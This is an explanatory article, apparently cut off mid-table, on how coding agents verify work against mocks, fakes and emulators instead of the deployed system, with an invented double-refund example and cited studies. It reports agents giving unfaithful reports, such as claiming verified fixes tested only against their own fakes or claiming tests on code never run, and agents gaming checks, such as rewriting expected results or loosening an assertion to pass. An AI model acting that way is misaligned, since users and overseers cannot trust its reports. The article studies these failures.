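# When AI agents verify their work against stand-ins instead of the deployed system

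## Agents, deployed systems and the stand-ins used to test them

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading and editing files and running commands on a computer. A developer gives it a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug, and gets back changed code and a written report. In the report, the agent often states that it tested its work and the tests passed. That statement can be true and the change can still fail in use, because the agent may have run its tests on something other than the software people use.

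The *deployed system* is the software or equipment that users depend on, in its real version, configuration and surroundings. A *stand-in* is anything a check runs on in place of that system or part of it. Programmers used stand-ins long before coding agents existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from ordinary software testing.

### What an agent does in one session

*How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes a session as three phases that blend into each other: gathering context, acting and verifying. An agent asked to fix failing tests might run the tests, read the errors, find the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again.

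Such an agent runs in a loop, which Bolin (2026) describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* for Codex CLI, OpenAI's equivalent. A program sends the user's instructions to the model, which returns either a final response or a request to use a tool, such as running a shell command. If the model requests a command, the program runs it, appends the output to the text so far and queries the model again. The loop can repeat many times and stops when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool request. Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for".

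That closing message is the report. The model writes it from the text accumulated during the session, and nothing in the basic loop checks it against the state of the machine. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* claims only that the agent "hands back something it believes works".

A session also leaves a *transcript*, the stored record of the agent's messages, its commands and their outputs. Claude Code writes one to a plain text file on the user's computer. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, call the same kind of record a trajectory and argue that many agent failures are visible only there. Even a complete transcript differs from the result. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent may end by reporting that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

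The *agent harness* is the program that surrounds the model and gives it tools, instructions and limits. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) proposes that a system counts as an agent harness if it runs a loop of reasoning, action and observation, gives the model tools, manages which text the model sees, and has at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys instructions. A *test harness*, a much older idea, is the program that sets up a test, runs it and scores the result. An evaluation harness, which grades agents on standard tasks, is a test harness with an agent as its subject. A session usually involves both an agent harness and a test harness. The agent harness runs the command that starts the test harness, which then prints how many tests passed.

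### Stand-ins, small and large

Suppose a shop, invented for illustration, has a refund service: a program that takes a customer's claim and asks an outside payment provider to return the money. A programmer who wants to test the refund service alone has to put something in the provider's place. A *test double* is a stand-in for one component inside an automated test. The name comes from the stunt double in films, according to Meszaros (2007), in *Test Double Patterns*, a catalogue that distinguishes five kinds:

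- A *dummy* fills a slot and does nothing. The refund function requires a customer-notes object that the test never uses, so the test passes in an empty one.
- A *stub* returns fixed answers. It replies "refunded" to every request, whatever the amount.
- A *spy* records calls for the test to inspect afterwards. Once the refund is done, the test looks up how many e-mails the service sent.
- A *mock* returns scripted answers, records how the code called it, and compares those calls with the ones the test's author expected. The test fails if the service requests the same refund again.
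- A *fake* is a working but much simpler version of the component. It keeps a list of refunds in memory and moves no money.

Many programmers use "mock" for all five kinds of test double. Hora and Robbes (2026) do the same in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, and they found that coding agents add these doubles to tests more often than other contributors do.

Some stand-ins replace more than one component, or replace the code under test itself. An agent may paste the refund function into a scratch file and test the copy. This *copied function* runs without the service's settings and doesn't change when somebody changes the original. A *reimplementation* is a new version of existing code or an existing procedure, written to behave like the original. For example, an agent that cannot start the project's test harness may write its own. A *staging copy* is a second installation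 of the whole system, kept for trial runs.

The last two kinds have standard definitions. The *Standard Glossary of Terms Used in Software Testing* (Hamburg and Born, 2021) defines an *emulator* as software that mimics the behaviour of hardware during testing, and a *simulator* as a component or system that behaves or operates like a given one. A phone emulator lets a developer open the shop's app on a laptop. A simulator might generate a day's worth of customers and bank responses. The glossary's earlier definition of an emulator covered any system that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and some sources still use this wider sense. In *Mocks, Fakes, Stubs and Dummies*, a summary of the five kinds of double, Meszaros gives an "in-memory database emulator" as an example of a fake.

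The important property of any stand-in is its *fidelity*, meaning how closely it matches what it replaces in the behaviour the check depends on. *Test Doubles*, a chapter by Trenk and Bly in the book *Software Engineering at Google*, describes a very crude double, a credit-card service that approves every charge. It is still good enough to test that a shop refuses expired cards, because the shop's code rejects an expired card before contacting the card service. Similarly, a fake for a hashing function (which turns data into a short identifying code) need not produce the same codes as the real one if the test depends only on their being unique. Neither double would be suitable for testing response times.

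Fidelity also applies to the environment a test runs in. In *Larger Testing*, another chapter of the Google book, Graves ranks test environments by fidelity. The lowest is a small piece of code bundled with its test. Higher up, the real programs run together on one machine, then across several machines as they do for users. The highest is production, the deployed system itself. Higher-fidelity environments cost more, and testing in production also increases the risk of harming users.

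An *integration fault* is a fault that appears only when components interact. For example, one program sends an amount in pounds and another reads it as pence, a date arrives in the wrong format, a reply arrives after the caller has stopped waiting, or a service lacks a permission it didn't need on the developer's laptop. Each component can still pass all its own tests. A stand-in replaces one of the components, so a test that uses it can expose the fault only if the stand-in reproduces the behaviour that causes it.

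### The double refund

Customers of the invented shop sometimes receive the same refund twice, and the owner asks an agent to fix this. The agent reads the code and finds that the service resends a refund request when the payment provider takes too long to respond, even though the first request may have gone through. It changes the service to look up the first request after a timeout instead of sending another. The agent has no access to the provider, so it writes a fake payment provider, a small class that keeps refunds in memory and raises an exception (an error signal) to simulate a timeout when a test requires one. It writes 24 tests against the fake, all of which pass, and reports that it has fixed the double refunds and verified the fix.

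On a timeout, the real provider returns an ordinary response with the status "pending" instead of raising an exception. This status means that the refund may still go through. The agent's new code handles only exceptions, so the response goes to older code in the service, which treats every status except "refunded" as a failure and tries again. Both requests succeed, and the customer gets the money twice.

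All 24 results are correct, but they show that the service behaves properly with a provider that raises an exception on timeout, which the shop does not have. The agent wrote both the timeout handling and the simulated timeout, so it built the same mistaken assumption into both, and the tests showed that the two agreed. Human programmers also make this mistake. Graves observes that the engineer who defines a mock usually did not write the component it replaces and can be misinformed about what that component does.

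In a similar real case, from the sessions collected in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent tested a plugin's start-up with a mock in place of the client program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt.

### Three questions about a claim of verification

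Several other things can lie behind the words "all tests pass", and they call for different responses. Three questions separate them:

1. What did the agent execute?
2. Where did the behaviour of the thing it executed come from?
3. What did the agent report?

In the refund case, the agent ran the service's real code against a fake provider. The fake behaved as the agent assumed the real provider would. The agent reported that the fix works but did not mention the fake.

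If only the third answer changes, the result is an honest isolated test. The agent runs the same 24 tests on the same fake, and reports that they pass against a provider it wrote itself and that it has not tried the real one. For the plugin, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* suggests a similar faithful wording. It begins by stating that standalone initialization with a mock client completed in 19 milliseconds, so the user knows what remains to be tried.

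Altering a test is a different problem from using a stand-in. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of the signals used to reward coding agents in training, has a category for agents that change what determines whether a result counts as correct: the tests themselves, their expected outputs, or the markers that cause a test to be skipped. At the shop, a test that expects one refund would fail if it found two, and the agent would change the expected number to two. Even if the altered test ran on the deployed system, with perfect fidelity, its pass would be worthless. The category is rather broad. It includes an agent that noted an instruction about leaving the tests alone and then wrote its own separate test file in the project's test directory, which does not change the result of any existing test.

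An agent may also report a test that it never ran, or that it ran only on an earlier draft of the code. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with their transcripts and found six reports that the records contradicted on tasks that involved building an agent from scratch. In four of the six, the builder claimed that code worked or that it had verified the code, but that code or the relevant path through it had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, vouched for a finished program on two development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

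Agents seem to rarely invent test runs, at least on small tasks. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested fourteen combinations of model and agent harness in eighteen short runs each and compared every final message with the command log. It counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests had passed without running any, did not mention a destructive command, or said almost nothing about its edits. Gemini CLI did one of these things in five runs and Claude Code in two, while most of the combinations never did. Because the count combines all three behaviors, the rate of invented test runs alone may be even lower.

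Applied to the refund service, the questions give these answers:

| Case | What the agent executed | Where the behaviour came from | What the agent reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in presented as the deployed system | The service with a fake provider | The agent's assumption about timeouts | "Double refunds fixed and verified" |
| Honest isolated test | The service with a fake provider | The agent's assumption about timeouts | "24 tests pass against a fake; real provider not tried" |
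| Altered test | The service, with either provider | The provider used, but the agent rewrote the expected result after a failure | "All tests pass" |
| Test reported but never run | Nothing, or an earlier version of the code | No run of the final code to trace it to | "All tests pass" |

Two fakes with similar code can deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on where their behaviour comes from. It may come from a guess, from the provider's documentation or from recordings of real traffic, which Graves calls Google's most popular approach to standing in for outside services. Trenk and Bly prefer that it come from the people who maintain the real component, with contract tests run on both versions to keep them in agreement.

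### Why engineers test in isolation

The agent's decision to write a fake was ordinary good practice. One reason programmers use fakes is that they want to run their tests after every small change, and slow tests make that impractical. Trenk and Bly point out that an extra second per test may be reasonable with five tests but not with 500. Meszaros describes replacing a database with in-memory tables, which made the tests run 50 times faster.

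Isolated tests are also repeatable. A test that fetches a page from a real server can fail because the server is overloaded or somebody has edited the page, even though the code under test hasn't changed. After enough false alarms, engineers stop paying attention to failures. The system clock causes similar trouble. Meszaros gives the example of a function that should display "Midnight" at midnight. With the real clock, the test for this would have to run at midnight, but with a stub that supplies the time, it can run at any hour.

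A double can also produce a rare failure on demand. Meszaros calls a stub that injects errors a Saboteur, and the shop's fake acts as one when it raises its exception. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the shop's problem. A payment function can try a charge up to three times. In the test, a mock of the bank's client raises a timeout on the first call and approves the second. The faulty version of the function makes a third call after the approval. It still returns the right answer, so a check of the answer alone passes, and only the mock's count of calls (three, where the test expects two) exposes the fault. A trial on the real system could easily miss this repeated charge, because it would be hard to get a real bank to fail once and then succeed on request. However, the test assumes that the bank's client signals a timeout with an exception,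 and that assumption was false at the shop.

Finally, testing against a deployed system can do harm. Trenk and Bly mention the transaction fees that a real card service would charge for test payments. Graves advises against letting automated tests call a real third-party service at all, partly because of such costs and partly because the third party may not offer a shared test environment. Tests that write to a production system change its data, sometimes in ways that users can see. The danger is greater with an agent than with a careful person, since an agent may issue dozens of commands in a row. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it so that it can restore the file later, but Anthropic warns that these snapshots don't cover actions on databases, outside services or deployments. An agent that tested refunds on the live provider could move real money with no way to undo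 it.

Testers often have little choice but to use a stand-in. Ning and colleagues cite a study by Spadini and others, which found that 83% of the tests that used mocks did so because the real component was hard to set up, unreliable or unavailable. Huo and colleagues note that testing a complete flow from user to final outcome typically requires a deployed or nearly deployed environment and a way to observe effects in outside systems.

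Trenk, Bly and Meszaros attach conditions to this case for doubles. Trenk and Bly still prefer the real component wherever it is fast, predictable and simple to set up. Meszaros points out that a double puts the software in a different configuration from the one it will have in production. He asks for at least one test without any double and warns against replacing the part that the test is meant to verify. At the shop, that part was the exchange between service and provider after a timeout, and the fake replaced half of it. The shop had no test in which the service received the provider's own response to a timeout.

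## How much a passing test on a stand-in tells you

A passing test on a stand-in is evidence against only the faults it could have revealed, so its value depends on which faults those are.

### How a fault gets past the tests

The shop's refund service passed 24 tests against a fake payment provider, but it could still fail in use for any of several reasons.

The fault may be in the part that the stand-in replaced. Payment providers often supply a client library, which is code that runs inside the shop's service and sends its requests to the provider. Suppose this library automatically resends a request when the connection drops. The service requests one refund and the library sends two requests, but the tests never run the library because the fake replaces both it and the provider.

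The author may have built the same misunderstanding into both the code and the stand-in, as the agent did when it misunderstood how the provider responds to a timeout.

The real component may have changed since the author wrote the stand-in. If the provider renames its status "refunded" to "completed", the stand-in will keep returning "refunded" and the tests will keep passing. The deployed service, however, will treat "completed" as a failure and repeat refunds that already succeeded.

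The stand-in may differ from the deployed system in configuration, permissions or data. The agent's fix looks up the first request after a timeout, but the shop's access key may let the service create refunds and not look them up. If the service treats the refused lookup as "no refund found", it sends another request. The fake doesn't check keys, so a test against it won't reveal this problem. The test data may also be too uniform. If every test payment is in pounds, the tests will miss the fault in a service that multiplies every amount by 100 to convert pounds to pence. That service will refund 100 times too much to a customer who paid in Japanese yen, because the yen has no smaller unit in use.

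Finally, timing and stored state may differ. The fake adds each refund to its list immediately, so a lookup always finds it. The real provider might take several seconds to list a new refund, so the service could check too early, find nothing and send a second request. The fake also starts every test with an empty list, whereas the deployed service may restart with dozens of refunds half finished.

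### The probability of a fault after a pass

Let *p* be the probability, before testing, that a change contains a fault, and let *r* be the share of such faults that the check would reveal. Assume for now that a correct change always passes.

A pass can then come about in two ways. Either the change is correct, which has probability 1 − p, or it is faulty and the check misses the fault, which has probability p(1 − r). These add up to 1 − pr. The probability of a fault after a pass is the faulty portion of that total:

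P(fault | pass) = p(1 − r) / (1 − pr)

For example, suppose that 30 of every 100 changes are faulty, so p = 0.3:

| Share of faults revealed (r) | Faulty changes caught | Changes that pass | Faulty changes among them | Probability of a fault after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 12 | 88 | 18 | about 20% |
| 0.9 | 27 | 73 | 3 | about 4% |

The formula does not include the number of tests, so running 24 tests instead of five helps only if the extra tests reveal faults that the first five would miss.

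*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gives a rough idea of p. It tested ten coding agents on chains of 20 requests drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects, with hidden tests run after each request. The agents submitted every request as finished, but 16% to 34% failed the hidden tests, depending on the model. Some of these failures came from building on an earlier mistake. When the agents received requests individually rather than in chains, only about 5% failed. So a p of 0.3 is realistic for long unattended work and pessimistic for a single small change.

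These are failure rates after the agents had run their own tests. Cuadron and Gupta found that those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. Either a low r or false alarms would explain this. If a check fails correct changes as often as faulty ones, the changes that pass contain the same proportion of faults as before, however many faults the check reveals. The formula above is therefore a best case.

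### Why more tests of the same kind stop helping

Suppose that 20 of the 30 faulty changes have a fault in the service's own code, and the other 10 have one at the boundary with the provider, which is replaced by the fake. Tests with the fake can reveal only the first group. Perfect tests would catch all 20 and pass the other 80 changes. Ten of those 80 are faulty, so the probability of a fault after a pass is 12.5%, and more tests with the same fake cannot reduce it.

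The last improvements to such tests also help little. If the tests catch 18 of the 20 code faults, 12 of the 82 changes that pass are faulty, or about 15%. Catching all 20 lowers this to 12.5%. If the developer instead keeps the imperfect tests and adds one trial with the real provider that reveals half of the boundary faults, 7 of the 77 remaining changes are faulty, or about 9%.

Tests that use the same fake all miss the same boundary faults, so a long list of passes can look like stronger evidence than it is. If each test missed half of all faults, ten tests together would miss only about one fault in a thousand, provided the misses were independent. When the tests share a fake, their misses are far from independent.

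### When the code and the stand-in share a mistake

For the agent's mistaken belief about timeouts, r is zero. The fake raises an exception on a timeout, as the agent believed the provider would, so the 24 tests pass. The provider actually returns "pending", so the agent's code is wrong. The tests would have passed whether the belief was true or false, so the pass carries no information about it. With r = 0, the formula returns p.

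Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, make the same argument about an agent that misreads a specification and then writes both the program and its tests from that misreading. Having a second agent write the tests helps only if that agent does not pick up the same misreading, for example by reading the first agent's code.

The experiment used three services that store data between requests and 46 faults that the experimenters planted to see whether the tests would catch them. A verifier that started without the builder's conversation caught more of these faults than the builder's own tests did, though in rare cases it expected the wrong result. Switching to a model from a different company did not increase the number caught. Because the builder's original programs were correct, the experiment measured what the builder forgot to test, not how often a builder misreads a specification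 and then confirms the misreading.

Tests written from finished code can also repeat its mistakes. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an earlier study in which language models writing tests tended to record what the code did as the expected result, instead of what it was supposed to do. In a follow-up on small functions, generating the tests from faulty code lowered the share of faults detected from 25% to about 14%. With p at 0.3 and no false alarms, passing tests that detect 25% of faults would lower the probability of a fault from 30% to 24%, and passing tests that detect 14% would lower it to 27%.

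### Whether separate authors make separate mistakes

One possible remedy is to have someone else write the stand-in, in the hope that two authors will not make the same mistake. Engineers have long done something similar in *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program, and the system runs the versions side by side and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will very rarely fail on the same input.

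Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that earlier researchers had tested heavily.

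Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 126 such cases, given how often each program failed. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent on paper but can give a different answer in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but other students tested for only one of the two. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and different people make mistakes on the same parts.

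Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described it inaccurately. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using coding agents built on 23 models, and got a similar result. Among the 48 programs that passed the initial 200 cases, two or more failed together on 429 cases in a million, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. It appeared in programs by different agents and in all three programming languages. Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

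So a second author offers some protection, but less than if the two authors' mistakes were independent. An agent that writes the refund service and the fake provider in one session lacks even this protection. Neither experiment measured that case. Both compared programs that solve the same problem, whereas a service and its fake are two sides of an exchange. Both also used a single small problem with a lot of geometry. The mistakes had a different cause too. The students had enough information to get the geometry right, but the agent could not deduce how the provider reports a timeout, and a second author without access to the provider would also have had to guess.

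### Where faults remain after a proof

The calculation with 20 code faults and 10 boundary faults assumed perfect tests of the code. *Formal verification* is the closest that real software comes to this. Developers write a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and a computer checks every step. The proof covers all possible inputs, but it relies on assumptions about everything outside the verified code.

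Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three formally verified programs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several machines and keeps their copies of the same data consistent. The researchers read the code and ran it with a tool that duplicated network messages, interrupted disk writes and produced operating system errors.

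They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the tools that run the proof, and two were in the specifications. They found none in the protocols, the notoriously difficult rules the machines use to coordinate, although they spent more than eight months on the work and searched specifically for protocol bugs.

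Many of the bugs match the ways a fault could get past the shop's tests. Chapar relied on the network delivering each message once. When the network duplicated a message, the server applied the old update a second time and could overwrite a newer value. Verdi relied on receiving a client's whole request in one piece, and crashed when only part arrived. It also deleted its old saved data before it had safely written the new version, so a crash in between lost both.

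Other bugs let verification pass whether or not the code was correct. The proof program that came with IronFleet crashed because its supporting libraries were built for a different type of processor. A bug in another tool hid the crash and reported every program as verified, even one that asserted something false. One check in a Chapar client tested a condition that was always true at that point in the code, so it could never fail.

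The verification was still valuable. Over one year, users and developers of four comparable unverified systems reported 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals directly, since the unverified systems are much larger and in real use, while the verified ones are research prototypes. They attribute the lack of protocol bugs in the verified systems to redundancy, because a bug survives only if the developers make one mistake in the code and a matching one in the specification or the tools.

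An agent's tests provide the same kind of redundancy against slips. If the agent types the wrong variable name in the refund service, it is unlikely to make a matching slip in the fake, so a test will probably fail. A false belief about the provider goes into both, so the tests offer no such protection. The study does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary software. Three prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers concentrated on the programs' own code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs in the operating system or elsewhere. But the study does show that faults can persist at the boundary after very thorough checking of the code.

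### Proofs, models and running machines

Computer scientists and philosophers argued about this gap in the 1980s. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) opens with an incident from October 1960, when an American warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The station's radar had detected its own signals reflected off the rising moon, which the designers had not anticipated.

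Smith argues that designers always work from a model, a simplified description of the part of the world their program has to deal with. They write both the specification and the program in terms of this model. A proof of correctness shows that the program agrees with the specification, but not whether the model agrees with the world. A flawless proof for the warning system could still have left out the moon. He applies the same reasoning to simulations, which also run on a model. He therefore regards a proof as extra insurance and insists that people also try a program where it will be used.

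Fetzer (1988) goes further in *Program verification*, arguing that mathematicians can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but no proof can guarantee how a running program will behave because it is a physical process in a machine. He concludes that completely reliable verification of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, accepts that a model differs from the thing modelled, but is less pessimistic about what proofs about the model can tell us. All applied mathematics has this gap. An astronomer proves theorems about a model of the solar system and trusts them as facts about the planets because the model's predictions keep coming true. Engineers can test a model of a computer in the same way, and Barwise considers such models better than most because people built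 the machines and understand them well. He warns against forgetting that the model and the thing modelled are different, an error he calls the "Fallacy of Identification".

He is much less confident about models of a program's surroundings. He writes that many bugs come from situations or uses that nobody anticipated, and that modelling users is far harder than modelling a computer. This supports part of Smith's case. It also suggests that the processor running the refund service deserves more trust than the agent's model of the payment provider.

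Current practice combines proof with testing. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) argues that Fetzer's objection works only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether. He asked a colleague what remains to be tested in seL4, a formally verified operating system kernel. The list included code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations it does not cover, timing, and integration with other software.

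The fake provider is a model in this sense, and it makes the testable prediction that the real provider will raise an exception after a timeout. A single timeout from the real provider would have disproved this. If the real provider had raised an exception, that would have supported the fake's behaviour for that kind of timeout, but not for delayed lookups, missing permissions or payments in yen. Paulson compares a computer system to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it, and he warns against generalising from a few successful runs as one might after test-driving an ordinary car.

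## What tests with mocks miss

A researcher could measure what tests with mocks miss by testing the same code twice, once with mocks and once with the real component, and then counting its failures in use. Few have tried this, and researchers more often examine the mocks themselves or work backwards from failures in production.

### The same tools tested three ways

*Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) comes close to the direct experiment. Its agent operates an Android phone by tapping and typing on the screen. The agent can save steps if it also has tools, which are short Python functions that read or change an app's stored data. One tool sets an alarm by writing a row into the Clock app's database.

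Their system, DroidTool, uses other agents to make these tools. The agents start from descriptions, written by people, of how each app stores its data. They proposed 121 tools, wrote the code, generated tests, and repaired whatever failed for up to eight rounds. Lee and colleagues ran the testing and repair in three versions:

- **With mocks.** The tests ran on an ordinary computer without Android. Mocks replaced the functions that send commands and files to the phone. The rest of the tool's code ran for real, in some tests on a small temporary database that the test created.
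- **Singly on an emulator.** Each test called one tool on an emulated phone, which returned to the same saved state before every test.
- **In linked sequences on an emulator.** A test might create a note with one tool, read it with another and delete it with a third.

The phone agent then worked through 335 tasks with the tools that had passed, and repeated the whole set twice more. Lee and colleagues also gave it all 121 tools with no testing at all:

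| How the tools were tested | Tools accepted | Tool calls per run | Calls that succeeded | Tasks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 121 | 483 | 73.4% | 74.0% |
| With mocks | 101 | 369 | 74.9% | 78.6% |
| Singly on an emulator | 82 | 344 | 78.8% | 76.2% |
| In linked sequences on an emulator | 113 | 517 | 90.2% | 79.2% |

The mocked tests barely changed how often tool calls failed. The failure rate was 26.6% without testing, 25.1% with mocked tests, and 9.8% with linked tests on the emulator.

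The untested tools often failed because they broke a rule of the app's database, expected a different table layout or sent a command that Android doesn't support. All of these faults occur when the tools interact with the phone, which the mocks replaced. For example, the recipe app Broccoli requires a value in the "favorite" column for every recipe. The tool for adding recipes left this value out, so the database rejected the new recipe. DroidTool found the error and repaired the tool. A temporary database would have accepted the recipe if the test's author had overlooked the same rule.

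When the agents tested each tool separately on the emulator, 21.2% of later calls still failed, and only 82 tools passed. The main difficulty was *preconditions*, or what must be true before a test can run. For example, a tool that deletes a note needs a note to delete. If the saved state had none, the test generator had to mark the tool as untestable, and DroidTool left it out. Calling the tool with an invented note number would have shown only that it rejects notes that don't exist. In the linked tests, the tool that creates notes supplied the note to delete.

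A test therefore shows little about behaviour it cannot reach, even when it uses a realistic component. The shop could have the same problem with a test account at the real payment provider. If the account has no past refunds, the test cannot show whether the service finds an earlier one. Mocks have an advantage here because a test can fill a temporary database with whatever rows it needs.

The mocked tests also rejected a working search tool for the note-taking app Joplin because a mock misrepresented the app. The tool was useful in later tasks. For the Clock app, though, the mocked tests exposed real faults, and fixing them improved the agent's performance on alarm tasks.

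Overall task success differed by only 0.6 percentage points between the mocked and linked versions, less than the standard deviation across the three runs of either version. The version with single tests on the emulator had more reliable calls than the mocked version but completed fewer tasks, possibly because it had fewer tools. An agent whose tool call fails can often finish the job by tapping through the app. The refund service has no such fallback, so the failure rate of the calls is more relevant to the shop than task success.

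The experiment provides only limited evidence about mocks. A call counted as successful if it produced no execution error, so a tool that set an alarm for the wrong hour would count as a success. The percentages also do not compare the same code on the same calls, because each version was repaired separately and the agent chose which tools to call. Some tools were still unreliable after the linked tests, including one that changes settings in the Wikipedia app, which failed in 6 of 27 calls.

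The later tasks also ran on an emulator, which is itself a stand-in. This favoured the linked tests, which ran in the same kind of environment. Lee and colleagues left out apps that keep their main data on remote servers, where more could go wrong between the tool and the data. The size of the gap on real phones is unknown.

### Mocks that run but behave differently

MockBench, a benchmark by Ning and colleagues, contains 165 tasks from open-source projects, 59 in Java and 106 in Python. For each task, the researchers took a working set of tests, removed the mocks, and asked a model or an agent to write them again.

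The missing code chose which components to replace, scripted how the replacements respond, and checked how the code under test called them. Ning and colleagues call each scripted response a "stub" and each check a "mock assertion", whereas Meszaros uses "stub" for a kind of test double.

Six models wrote the missing code in a single attempt. Three agents (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) could also run the tests and revise their work for up to five minutes. All three used DeepSeek-v4-pro, one of the six models. The researchers deleted the real components' code from the agents' workspace, so the agents had to infer each component's behavior from the code that calls it. The shop's agent was in a similar position with the payment provider.

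A program scores fidelity by comparing the new mocks with the original ones. It breaks each scripted response into five parts: the mock, the method called, the arguments, the kind of response and its value. In the shop's tests, these might be the provider, "refund", "£20 for order 17", "return a value" and "pending". A new response matches only if all five parts agree with the original.

*Precision* (P) is the share of the new responses that match, and *recall* (R) is the share of the reference responses that the new set reproduces. The final score, called F1, combines them:

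F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference has four responses and an agent writes five, of which three match. Precision is 60%, recall is 75% and F1 is about 67 out of 100. The same method, with different parts, gives scores for the choice of mocks and for the checks on calls. The averages were:

| | Java: six models | Java: three agents | Python: six models | Python: three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
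| Test cases that passed | 56.2% | 81.0% | 87.2% | 86.0% |
| F1, choice of what to mock | 77.7 | 83.6 | 84.1 | 82.2 |
| F1, scripted responses | 62.4 | 68.8 | 67.6 | 49.5 |
| F1, checks on calls | 61.6 | 62.4 | 72.4 | 44.6 |

Running tests helped the agents most in Java, where code with a wrong type or a missing import will not compile. The agents used the compiler's messages to correct these errors, and their scripted responses were also somewhat closer to the reference than the models' were. In Python, about as many test cases passed for the agents as for the models, but the agents' scripted responses and checks were much further from the reference.

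DeepSeek scored 64.5 by itself in Python on the values that scripted responses return, while the three agents built on it averaged 49.5. This comparison is fairer to the agents than the Python averages, because some of the six models in those averages may be better than DeepSeek.

A likely reason is that an agent can rarely learn from a failed test what the real component would have returned. The agent can use any value that lets the code finish. In one task from a financial trading library, the reference mock returned a series of specific numbers with some values missing. The agent's mock returned a series of ones, and the test passed.

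Giving the agents more time helped more tests pass but didn't make the mocks more faithful. In Python, the agents' average pass rate rose from 5.5% with one minute per task to 91.4% with ten. The F1 score for the mocks' scripted responses fell from 49.5 with five minutes to 47.3 with ten.

These scores measure agreement with a mock that someone else wrote, which may itself differ from the real component. Ning and colleagues extended existing tests for the Java tasks and wrote new ones for Python. A value that differs from the mock's may be equally plausible, so a score of 49.5 does not mean that half of the responses are unrealistic. An agent could also get a perfect score by reproducing a developer's mistake.

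The scoring even penalises some choices that make a test more realistic. In a task from Apollo, a configuration system, a model created a real configuration object where the reference used a mock. The researchers classified this as an error because the test could no longer observe the calls to that object. Trenk and Bly prefer real components where practical, so they might well have made the same choice.

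### Faults in the calls to a mock

A test with a mock can also miss mistakes in how the code under test uses the mock. To measure this, Ning and colleagues planted *seeded faults*, which are mistakes added deliberately to check whether a test detects them. Some faults repeated a call, which at the shop would mean a second refund request. Others changed one of a call's arguments, removed a call, added a forbidden call or swapped the order of two calls.

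The study included only faults that left the code's final answer correct and that the reference tests caught through their checks on calls, so the reference tests caught all of them by definition. The tests with new mocks caught 71% in Java and 86% in Python, averaged over the six models and three agents. GPT-5.5's tests caught 91% in Java and 96% in Python.

Running DeepSeek inside an agent again brought no clear benefit:

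| Setup | Java faults caught | Python faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek by itself | 68.9% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek in Claude Code | 70.7% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek in mini-SWE-agent | 64.2% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek in OpenCode | 60.0% | 81.9% |

Only test suites that passed on the correct code count here, so the rows do not all cover the same tasks.

The agents sometimes made a failing test pass by weakening its checks. In a task from the project Zipkin, the correct code calls a method exactly twice. Claude Code first wrote a check for one call, and the test failed. It then changed the check to "at least once" and the test passed, but the new check would also accept three or more calls. With the same change, the shop's test would require only at least one refund request, so it would accept a double refund.

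Ning and colleagues also compared DeepSeek's and the agents' mocks with the reference by hand and sorted the differences into ten types. In the shop's refund tests, they might look like this:

| Type of error | Example in the refund tests |
|---|---|
| Missing mock | The test replaces the provider but leaves the real e-mail service connected |
| Real object instead of a mock | The test uses a real customer record, so it cannot check the calls to it |
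| Missing response | The mock answers refund requests but has no scripted answer to a lookup |
| Conditions on the input lost | The mock approves every refund, while the reference refuses those over £100 |
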